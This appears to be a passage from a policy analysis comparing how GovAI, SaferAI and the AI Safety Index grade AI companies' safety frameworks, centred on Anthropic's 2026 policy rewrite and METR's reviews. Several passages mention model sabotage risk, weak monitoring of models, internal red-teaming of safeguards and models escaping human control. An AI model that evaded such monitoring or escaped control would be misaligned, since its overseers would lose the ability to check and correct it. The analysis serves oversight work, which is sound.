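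A written promise can have consequences even if a company made it for show. Under California's law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine deters empty promises only if they are specific enough to break. If a checklist accepts "we may pause" as a condition for halting development, a company can get credit for it while taking on almost no legal risk.

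Companies can also make a framework look more credible to expert graders than it is, by using polished explanations, long discussions of uncertainty and references to the right research. Experts are harder to mislead about the substance than graders using a checklist, but experts who see only the public text can't directly check whether the safeguards work.

Checklists can also fail to reward good practices that aren't listed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for a novel rule that teams must ask a dedicated data team before using data for research. But their scale capped each practice at 2 points, so a company couldn't earn extra for doing more than the government had asked. Soares thought most of the government's requests were fine but that the list left out important things, including independent risk assessments. A company that had commissioned one might have earned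 little credit for it.

The problem is worse when the list comes from what companies already do. METR derived its elements from existing frameworks, which is sensible for a description, but using the same list as a standard would let the industry set the criteria it is graded on. Titus's criteria have a milder version of this problem because they draw partly on the two frameworks they assess, though Titus meant them to be aspirational and found that no framework met most of them. MIRI reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and concluded that their mechanisms "leave dangerous gaps". Four of those five companies have all nine of METR's elements in their later frameworks.

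Alaga and colleagues give an extreme example of a good practice that a list could miss. They suggest that the ideal framework might be closer to refusing to train any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. Such a framework might contain no release safeguards or testing timetable, so it would do badly on METR's list, but an expert could give it an A for credibility.

List-makers can reduce this problem by accepting other ways to reach the same goal, as SaferAI does for some criteria, and by revising the list when companies invent something better. An expert can credit an unfamiliar practice without waiting for a revision, but such a practice usually has no track record, so the expert may reward an idea that sounds good and doesn't work.

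## Where does the same practice land in each scheme, and how does each judge a weakened commitment?

GovAI's rubric, SaferAI's criteria and the AI Safety Index often put the same practice under different headings. The heading affects how much a practice counts, and a practice with no heading may not count at all. This matters most when a company rewrites a promise, because the same change can lower its score in one scheme and raise it in another.

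### Ten practices in three schemes

The placements below follow each scheme's own definitions where those are specific enough. GovAI's rubric needs the most interpretation because Alaga and colleagues mostly named qualities, and many practices are relevant to a quality without being an indicator of it.

| Practice | GovAI's rubric | SaferAI's criteria | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Credibility | Risk analysis | Safety frameworks |
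| Safety margins | Robustness | Risk analysis | Safety frameworks |
| Pause commitment | No indicator; bears on credibility and feasibility | Risk analysis; decision rules under governance | Safety frameworks |
| Security of model weights | No indicator; bears on credibility and feasibility | Risk treatment | Safety frameworks for the promise; nothing for the spending |
| Staff and budget for safety | Feasibility and empowerment | No heading of its own; closest to governance | No indicator |
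| Named risk officer | Compliance | Risk governance | Safety frameworks |
| Whistleblower protection | No indicator; bears on compliance | Risk governance | Three indicators under governance and accountability; also safety frameworks |
| Third-party audit | External scrutiny | Risk governance | Safety frameworks for the promise; risk assessment for reviews of tests |
| Published test results | Credibility and transparency | Risk governance | Risk assessment |
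| Search for unknown risks | No indicator; closest to robustness | Risk identification | Safety frameworks |

Whistleblower protection is by far the most prominent of the four practices in the index. It accounts for three of the four indicators in the governance domain. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, it would make up 3/4 × 1/6 = 12.5% of a company's overall grade. Thresholds, safety margins and the promise to pause all fall under risk analysis, one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain, which would make up 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4%. Whistleblowing would count three times as much as the other three practices together, even before reviewers considered it again under risk governance.

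Reviewers choose their own weights, so the true figures are unknown. Nobody has argued that whistleblowing matters three times as much as deciding when to stop, though one can argue for giving it a lot of weight, since employees may be the only people who can reveal that a company has broken its other promises.

GovAI's rubric has a better reason for counting staff and budget twice, under feasibility and under empowerment. A company may have enough resources for its plan but not let the people responsible use them.

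The index has no indicator for staff or budget, but reviewers considered them anyway. For instance, the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Readers can't tell how much this lowered xAI's grades, or in which domain.

Security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fits clearly into SaferAI's scheme. But SaferAI scores only the written commitment, and the index leaves out security spending. Two companies with the same written security commitment would therefore get the same credit for it from both, even if one spent ten times as much on security. A GovAI-style audit could detect that difference.

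### "Assurance" and "risk assessment"

The label "assurance" is especially likely to mislead someone who moves between the schemes. In GovAI's rubric it concerns what outsiders can know, but in SaferAI's criteria it concerns how a model will behave.

One of SaferAI's assurance processes is a safety case, a structured argument that a system poses acceptable risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier models usually rest on the claim that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. A company could write an excellent safety case, describe the process well in its framework, and show the case to nobody. It would then do well on SaferAI's assurance criteria but give outsiders very little assurance in GovAI's sense. An annual audit of whether staff follow procedures would help the company little on SaferAI's assurance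 criteria but give outsiders more assurance in GovAI's sense.

The meaning of "risk assessment" varies even more. In ISO 31000, it covers identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. Alaga and colleagues use it for the part of a framework that describes how a company gathers evidence about a model's abilities. In the index, it means tests the company has actually run.

Google DeepMind's C-plus for risk assessment in the index is therefore a grade for testing. It shouldn't be compared with a SaferAI score for risk analysis and evaluation, which depends on the company's written risk tolerance and thresholds. A company could test its models thoroughly without saying which results would make it stop.

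### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is a good test of the schemes because it dropped the implied promise to pause and added several smaller commitments.

The promise to pause had an exception. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was firmer than it was.

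Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, once AI can dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about RAND's SL4, one level below SL5. Anthropic's own plan at that point is more modest and includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and tests of whether its models behave as intended.

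According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

The company still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models:

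1. It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then at least match their overall reduction of risk.

Neither covers a close race in which one of the leaders is careless. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for, so the promise to delay does not apply to the case that motivated the rewrite.

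The policy also no longer lists radiological and nuclear risks or refers to cyber operations. It removed a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from models with harmful aims of their own. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its newest model did not cross the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It had also begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so it continued some of what the threshold would have required after removing the formal requirement.

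In exchange, Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. In the reports, the company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution is small relative to its competitors'. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on the danger of misaligned models and another on how the policy has changed since the previous report.

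The roadmap's goals are explicitly not binding, but Anthropic reports on them publicly. One goal was to build an internal method for bypassing its own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged this itself, but by comparing the new system with bounty programmes it ran between April and September.

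None of the later versions whose changes Anthropic has described restores the old commitment. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, repeats that the company cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

### The case for the rewrite

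Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. This argument rests on the fact that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers. The company adds that if it fell behind, it would lose much of its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's earlier policy had left its highest levels of safeguards largely undefined. Anthropic says it could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This point deserves some credit, because a company that quietly filled the gaps with easy requirements could have kept its promise to pause, and most graders would have had trouble noticing.

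Williams and Freund also argue that when crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. Because the evidence is often ambiguous, this incentive could distort the company's judgement without anyone lying. If crossing the threshold didn't have these consequences, companies might report more honestly how dangerous their models are.

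But if a leading company had paused at great cost, governments would also have had a strong reason to believe that the danger was real, which might have helped to solve the collective problem. Williams and Freund doubt that a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway would have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it.

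Anthropic's chief executive has since moved some way towards that last demand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of frontier development. Unlike Anthropic's old promise, such a law would also bind careless competitors.

### How GovAI's rubric would treat it

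Nobody has published a grade for the rewrite under GovAI's rubric, so its effect on each criterion is a matter of inference.

Credibility would probably fall. Anthropic says its industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, and that it can't promise to follow them on its own. It expects to meet them anyway at the lower thresholds, but at the higher ones it could follow its whole policy and still leave risks that it considers too high.

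Robustness would probably fall too, since a commitment to stop helps when other safeguards turn out worse than expected. The policy also now specifies safeguards for only one capability level ahead, down from two.

Feasibility would rise because Anthropic has stopped promising things it may be unable to do. Compliance is harder to judge. Staff can report violations to more than one person, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. But a grader might trust new promises less after Anthropic withdrew an old one.

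Transparency should improve overall because the conditions that used to be in a footnote are now in the main text, and Anthropic has explained its reasons at length. One indicator, clarity, might get worse because the policy now calls for "strong" arguments instead of listing particular controls, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

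External scrutiny would improve a little. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. However, version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

These grades would show a trade, with a less protective plan that the company is more likely to follow. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely Anthropic was to pause under the old policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old policy would remove 90% of a risk if the company really did pause and 50% if it didn't, because its existing safeguards would remain. Suppose the new policy removes 55%, the extra five points coming from the scrutiny that Risk Reports attract. If p is the chance of a real pause, the old policy removes on average

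0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p

which is more than 55% whenever p is above 12.5%. Someone who thought the chance of a pause was 1 in 20 should prefer the new policy, and someone who thought it was 1 in 4 should prefer the old one. The comparison is sensitive to the other figures too. If Risk Reports reduced no risk at all, the old policy would be better at any p above zero, unless its incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold did some harm of its own.

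### How SaferAI's criteria would treat it

Stelling and colleagues want companies to commit to pausing development or deployment when they can't make their safeguards strong enough. The rewritten policy would lose points because it makes this commitment only in particular competitive situations. It could also lose points for covering fewer risks and specifying fewer safeguards in advance. It would keep most of its credit for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, a criterion on which Anthropic scored 75% and the median was zero. It might gain some points for transparency. These predicted changes are also inferences from the criteria.

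A gain on one criterion could easily cancel out a loss on another in the overall score. Suppose, using invented weights, that the criterion on halting made up 5% of its dimension and Anthropic's score on it fell from 75% to 25%. Each dimension is a quarter of the total, so the overall score would fall by 0.25 × 0.05 × 50, or about 0.6 percentage points. If a transparency criterion made up 10% of the governance dimension and rose by 25 points, the overall score would rise by the same amount (0.25 × 0.10 × 25). The total would be unchanged even though the company had given up its promise to stop. Any average of 65 criteria works in roughly this way, so a reader who wants to know about the promise has to look at the score for that criterion.

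SaferAI also takes frameworks at face value, which puts companies that admit their limits at a disadvantage. A promise to pause earns points whether or not the company would keep it, so Anthropic could have scored higher by leaving its old text unchanged. A scheme that rewarded every openly weakened commitment would be no better, because companies could earn points for abandoning commitments as long as they explained themselves well.

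The grade can also depend on which documents the grader reads. Anthropic says it uses separate compliance frameworks where laws such as California's define catastrophic risk differently or require more than its Responsible Scaling Policy covers. A grader who reads only that policy could mark the company down for omitting a commitment that it makes elsewhere and that may be legally binding.

### What the index panel decided

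The Future of Life Institute's panel is the only one of the three that has published a verdict on Anthropic's rewrite. It called on the company to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. One reviewer judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The panel still gave Anthropic a B-minus for its framework, the highest grade of any company in that domain. Reviewers praised its detailed definitions and threat models, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the provisions for outside review. Its overall grade was C-plus, unchanged from six months earlier, so readers could not tell from the grades alone that the panel had objections.

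Williams and Freund knew much the same facts as the panel but reached different conclusions. They gave more weight to honesty, while the panel was more worried about durability and the effect on other companies. The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases citing what competitors do. Williams and Freund share the fear that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. But that all four companies weakened their pledges doesn't establish that Anthropic's decision influenced the other three.

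### A delay that no policy required

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down anyway. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

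Earlier that month, the company had told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this on the company's expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, dated a day before the filing, said with some uncertainty that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

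Both statements can be correct, because by version 3.4 the threshold covered a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The schemes are poorly suited to recording what happened next. SaferAI's scores would stay the same because the framework's text did not change. Under GovAI's rubric, the delay would strictly count as compliance only if one of the two promises to delay applied, but moving 100 people to safety work would count towards feasibility. The index has no indicator for pausing or for safety staff, but its reviewers could still take the news into account in the next edition, probably under existential safety.

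The delay is some evidence that a company can show restraint without having promised to. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would have kept the old commitment, which had no time limit and could have required a delay much longer than six weeks. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Outsiders also have less reason to count on a voluntary delay happening again.

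### Small revisions and missing explanations

Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. The second version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. This is plausible, since a hurried test may miss what a model can do.

Under the new interval, the same tests would have been almost three months early, so adherence would have improved without any change in the company's behaviour. The company's score on SaferAI's criterion for testing frequency would probably have stayed the same, because the criterion gives credit for specifying an interval, not for choosing a short one.

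The second version also replaced a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones with a more general requirement, because Anthropic thought the science was too immature to support a precise figure. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, the company narrowed their security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant threats didn't depend much on employees stealing a model. Each change has a reasonable explanation, but together they made several commitments easier to meet, and a grader would have to compare the versions to notice.

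Fine-grained criteria help when a revision strengthens one part of a framework and weakens another. Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment and use of models inside the company, but the index panel concluded that the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. Under SaferAI's criteria, the wider coverage would raise the score for risk identification and the weaker commitment would lower the score for risk analysis, whereas the index combined both into a single grade of C.

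xAI's fuller framework has a similar split. Reviewers found some of its threat modelling useful, but no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. SaferAI has separate criteria for modelling a threat and for deciding whether to go ahead, so xAI could gain on the first without hiding its weakness on the second. In the index, xAI's overall grade fell from D to F, but so many other things affect that grade that the fall reveals almost nothing about the framework.

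Stelling and colleagues tracked how revisions affected frameworks' scores and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping old versions online, logging its changes and publishing marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, though its policy page lists none for version 3.0, the largest revision.

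Even a good change log can leave it unclear whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons applied to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, a model had to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (perhaps hundreds), but the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold seems to require more ability but less harm. Its wording is more precise, so SaferAI's criteria would probably reward it, but a grader would need a threat model to tell whether the safeguards now apply earlier or later.

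## How much of each scheme can be graded from outside the company?

By comparing every version of a framework, a grader learns only what the company has written down. To learn more, the grader needs survey answers from the company, evidence of its public conduct, or confidential access to its staff and records. The three schemes use these kinds of evidence to very different extents.

| Evidence | GovAI's rubric | SaferAI's criteria | AI Safety Index |
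|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | Transparency; the stated case for credibility and robustness | All 65 criteria | Safety frameworks |
| Public conduct | External scrutiny; the company's record of keeping promises | None | Most of the other five domains |
| The company's answers to a survey | None | None | Whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, safety teams |
| Confidential access | Most of adherence; unpublished test results | None | None |

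The column for GovAI's rubric is partly a matter of judgement, because Alaga and colleagues don't assign a type of evidence to each criterion.

Adherence is the hardest of the scheme's three categories to grade from outside. An outsider can reasonably try to grade four of its nine indicators: the difficulty of the commitments, the competence of the developer, ownership and oversight. The other five are the resources committed, incentives, monitoring, access to resources and autonomy, and most of the evidence on these is in budgets, bonus schemes and internal messages. For example, a framework can state that a safety officer may delay a release, but only insiders know whether she has done so and how it affected her career.

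Assurance is much easier to grade, almost by definition, since it concerns what outsiders can establish. Effectiveness is in between, because an outsider can follow the argument for a safeguard but often can't see the test results behind it.

### Why SaferAI reads only frameworks

After its 2024 ratings, SaferAI narrowed its evidence to frameworks, partly to be fair to companies that publish less. Stelling and colleagues give another reason, which is that a framework formally commits a company to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something it did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a grader can't tell whether the company still does it or abandoned it after one experiment.

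Another reason is that model cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently. Stelling and colleagues say the decision trades scope for rigour.

SaferAI may underrate a company that does more than it publishes and overrate one that does less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues defend the underrating by saying that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. A company might object that detailed commitments expose it to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues consider this exposure part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

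That answer is reasonable if the purpose is to hold companies to account. It is less useful to an investor who wants to know which company is more likely to have an accident, because a safeguard works whether or not anyone has published it.

The overrating is harder to defend, and Stelling and colleagues don't claim to have solved it. Their example is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 without a model card, despite promising to share test results. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, released in August, omitted those thresholds.

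SaferAI's method catches the removal of the thresholds, since the final text is less specific. It doesn't catch the missing model card.

Outsiders could notice this lapse because xAI had promised to publish something. If it had promised only to run the tests, and had then skipped them, there might have been no public trace. Any tally of known breaches will therefore overrepresent broken promises about publication relative to those about what happens inside the company.

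### Asking the companies

The AI Safety Index counts public conduct, so its reviewers can mark a company down for a lapse like xAI's. The Future of Life Institute can also draw on its survey of the companies. In 2026, sixteen of the survey's questions were about whistleblowing; nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams; six about outside testing before release; and three about the use of models inside the company.

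Five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall scores. Better-run companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given reviewers evidence that raised the grades. Taking part in the survey is also an indicator under information sharing, so a company gets some credit just for replying. But Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88, only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

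Survey answers and frameworks share a weakness because the company writes both. A survey is still useful because a topic is harder to avoid when the company is asked about it directly. A company may leave whistleblowing out of its framework without thinking about it, but is unlikely to overlook the subject when answering 16 questions about it.

### What METR found inside Anthropic's Risk Reports

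Some of the best evidence of what outsiders miss comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports with access to nonpublic material.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers' best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. A more capable model could undermine this kind of reassurance even if the company kept every safeguard in place.

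They were much more critical of the report as evidence. They judged that it fell far short of what Anthropic would need to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An invented example shows why this doubt matters. Suppose a reader initially estimates a 20% chance that the risk is high. The methods give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. A reassuring result should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If the methods missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

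Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly without being able to tell.

Jurkovic and colleagues found this out with fairly modest access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after getting the company's comments. The veto still matters because if a company can block reviews, the public may see only the ones the company finds acceptable.

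An earlier review shows that a company can reach the right conclusion about its risk but support it with a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and it cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which a reader with only Anthropic's summary could hardly have noticed.

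METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the report to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So confidential access helped to expose the flaws in Anthropic's argument, but much of the support for the conclusion came from outside the report.

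Reviewers with confidential access can also check whether a company has used secrecy to hide bad news. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. METR (2026) assessed the redactions themselves in its March review of a later sabotage report. Ordinary readers can't assess redactions because they see only that something is missing.

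### More access, less to show

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access that employees have. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has company equipment and workspace.

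A team inside the company would have close to the access that someone grading adherence would want. It could see whether the safety staff got the computing time they asked for, and could follow a release decision as it happened instead of reading about it months later.

The public may not see the evidence, however. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

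Anthropic had removed nothing from the lightweight October review, so in this case readers had to take more of the deeper review on trust. The added depth may be worth that if they have good reason to trust the reviewer. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. Readers can't examine that evidence and interpret it themselves.

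*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR doesn't deserve that much trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

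The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The point about independence is harder to assess. In its reviews of the February and August Risk Reports, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low while criticising or qualifying the company's case. An honest reviewer would write this if it were true, but so might one reluctant to contradict the company's conclusion. METR's published criticisms do at least make it unlikely that Anthropic dictated the text.

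Confidential access is also a poor basis for ranking companies unless they all grant it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a third of the companies with frameworks, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside companies. If a grader used the findings to lower those four companies' scores, a company that had refused to take part would rise in the ranking. More companies may grant access in future, since Anthropic says that companies which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

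### Checking procedure and checking substance

METR's reviews of the Risk Reports mainly assess whether Anthropic is right about the risk. They don't establish whether the company did everything its framework requires. A compliance review, as Homewood and colleagues use the term, checks that, and Anthropic's policy requires such a check every year.

Anthropic could pass every part of a procedural review of its February Risk Report even though METR found the report's evidence inadequate. The reviewer would check whether the company published the report on schedule, covered the required subjects and got the right people to approve it. A company could also break its framework without putting anyone in danger, for example by skipping a required test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

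Compliance reviews are more limited, but reviewers can check dates, signatures and logs without first settling how dangerous the model is, and two reviewers are fairly likely to agree. Reviewers can also detect habits, which matter because a company that skips a test on a harmless model may skip it on a dangerous one.

In practice it is hard to keep procedure and substance apart, because many duties apply only once a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company wrongly decides that its model is below a threshold and a compliance reviewer accepts this, the reviewer can find that the company fulfilled all its duties without checking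 the ones that apply above the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic worry about auditing. She points out that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts partly because accountants agree on what counts as revenue, but there is no such agreement on what counts as an adequately controlled model.

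Her objection applies mostly to promises of substance, such as a promise to make a strong argument that risk is contained. An auditor can already verify that a company ran its tests every six months, as promised. But if reviews cover only promises like that, they will leave out the ones that matter most. Her title suggests making the evidence public as a remedy, so that standards can develop. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for relying on evaluators, which is that it can't publish some of the evidence.

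For some SaferAI criteria, Stelling and colleagues compromise by giving credit for third-party audits even where a company makes no firm public commitment, since an auditor can verify what the company actually does. They base this credit on the written provision, regardless of how good the auditors are.

### What fines could change

A law can make a framework's text better evidence of what a company does by making the framework expensive to ignore. Stelling and colleagues think the fines under California's Senate Bill 53, up to $1 million per violation, may help bring companies' practice into line with their commitments. If they do, SaferAI's method will overrate fewer companies.

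The same fines give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company has 40 specific commitments and a 5% chance each year of accidentally breaking each one. It should expect two violations a year, which could cost up to $2 million if the state detected and proved both. If it rewrote 30 of the commitments as things it "may" do, it would expect one violation every two years and save up to $1.5 million a year without making anyone safer.

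These fines are small for a leading AI company and small compared with the value of an early launch, so a company determined to skip a test might accept the fine. An official finding that it had broken its own safety rules could hurt more, because customers, investors and people suing the company could cite it. That would give companies more reason to follow their rules, but also more reason to write them vaguely.

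It is too early to tell how strongly companies will react, but one case has already caused a dispute. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues kept grading the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

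As Mowshowitz summarises the dispute, neither side's argument was about fines, so the episode doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid them. But having two documents does create a problem for graders. If the state enforces only the compliance framework, a company could earn a high score for its voluntary policy while risking fines only for violating the weaker compliance framework.

Fines could also make text-only grading underrate some companies. A cautious company might keep testing its models every three months but delete the schedule from its framework to avoid risking a $1 million fine over one late test. SaferAI would then lower the company's score even though its testing hadn't changed. California's rule that companies must publish and justify material changes would make such a deletion easier to notice, but it wouldn't help if a company left the schedule out of its first framework.

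## Should a framework have to say how much risk it accepts?

A company could write precise commitments, keep all of them and have an auditor confirm it, without ever disclosing its risk tolerance, the likelihood of catastrophe it is prepared to accept. Ideally, a risk tolerance specifies both a severity of harm and a probability. Without it, graders can check whether the company follows its plan, but they have to guess what the plan is supposed to achieve.

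### What counts as a tolerance

Readers can easily mistake a capability threshold or a definition of severe harm for a risk tolerance. A capability threshold, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, marks the point at which a company must add safeguards or stop. A definition of severe harm, such as an attack that kills 1,000 people, describes what the company wants to prevent. A company could publish both without saying whether it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an attack every year, or only 1 in a million.

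*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit that includes the probability of harm. The paper treats a model's abilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. At the time, companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. A capability threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict as well as too lax. For example, a model that helps people make a pathogen may not need such costly safeguards if hospitals already stock an effective vaccine against it.

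### The harms that companies have put numbers on

Some companies do give figures for severe harm, and so does California's law on frameworks.

| Source | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

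Stelling and colleagues quote the company figures from 2025 versions of the frameworks. xAI's figures apply to weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. California's figures help define which risks count as catastrophic, so they affect what a framework has to cover but don't limit how much risk a company may take.

An attack that killed 500 people would be well above the harm threshold for xAI and California but below OpenAI's. xAI's lower threshold doesn't make it the more cautious company. If xAI accepted a 1 in 10 chance each year of passing its threshold and OpenAI accepted 1 in a million, OpenAI would be much stricter. Neither company states the probability it accepts.

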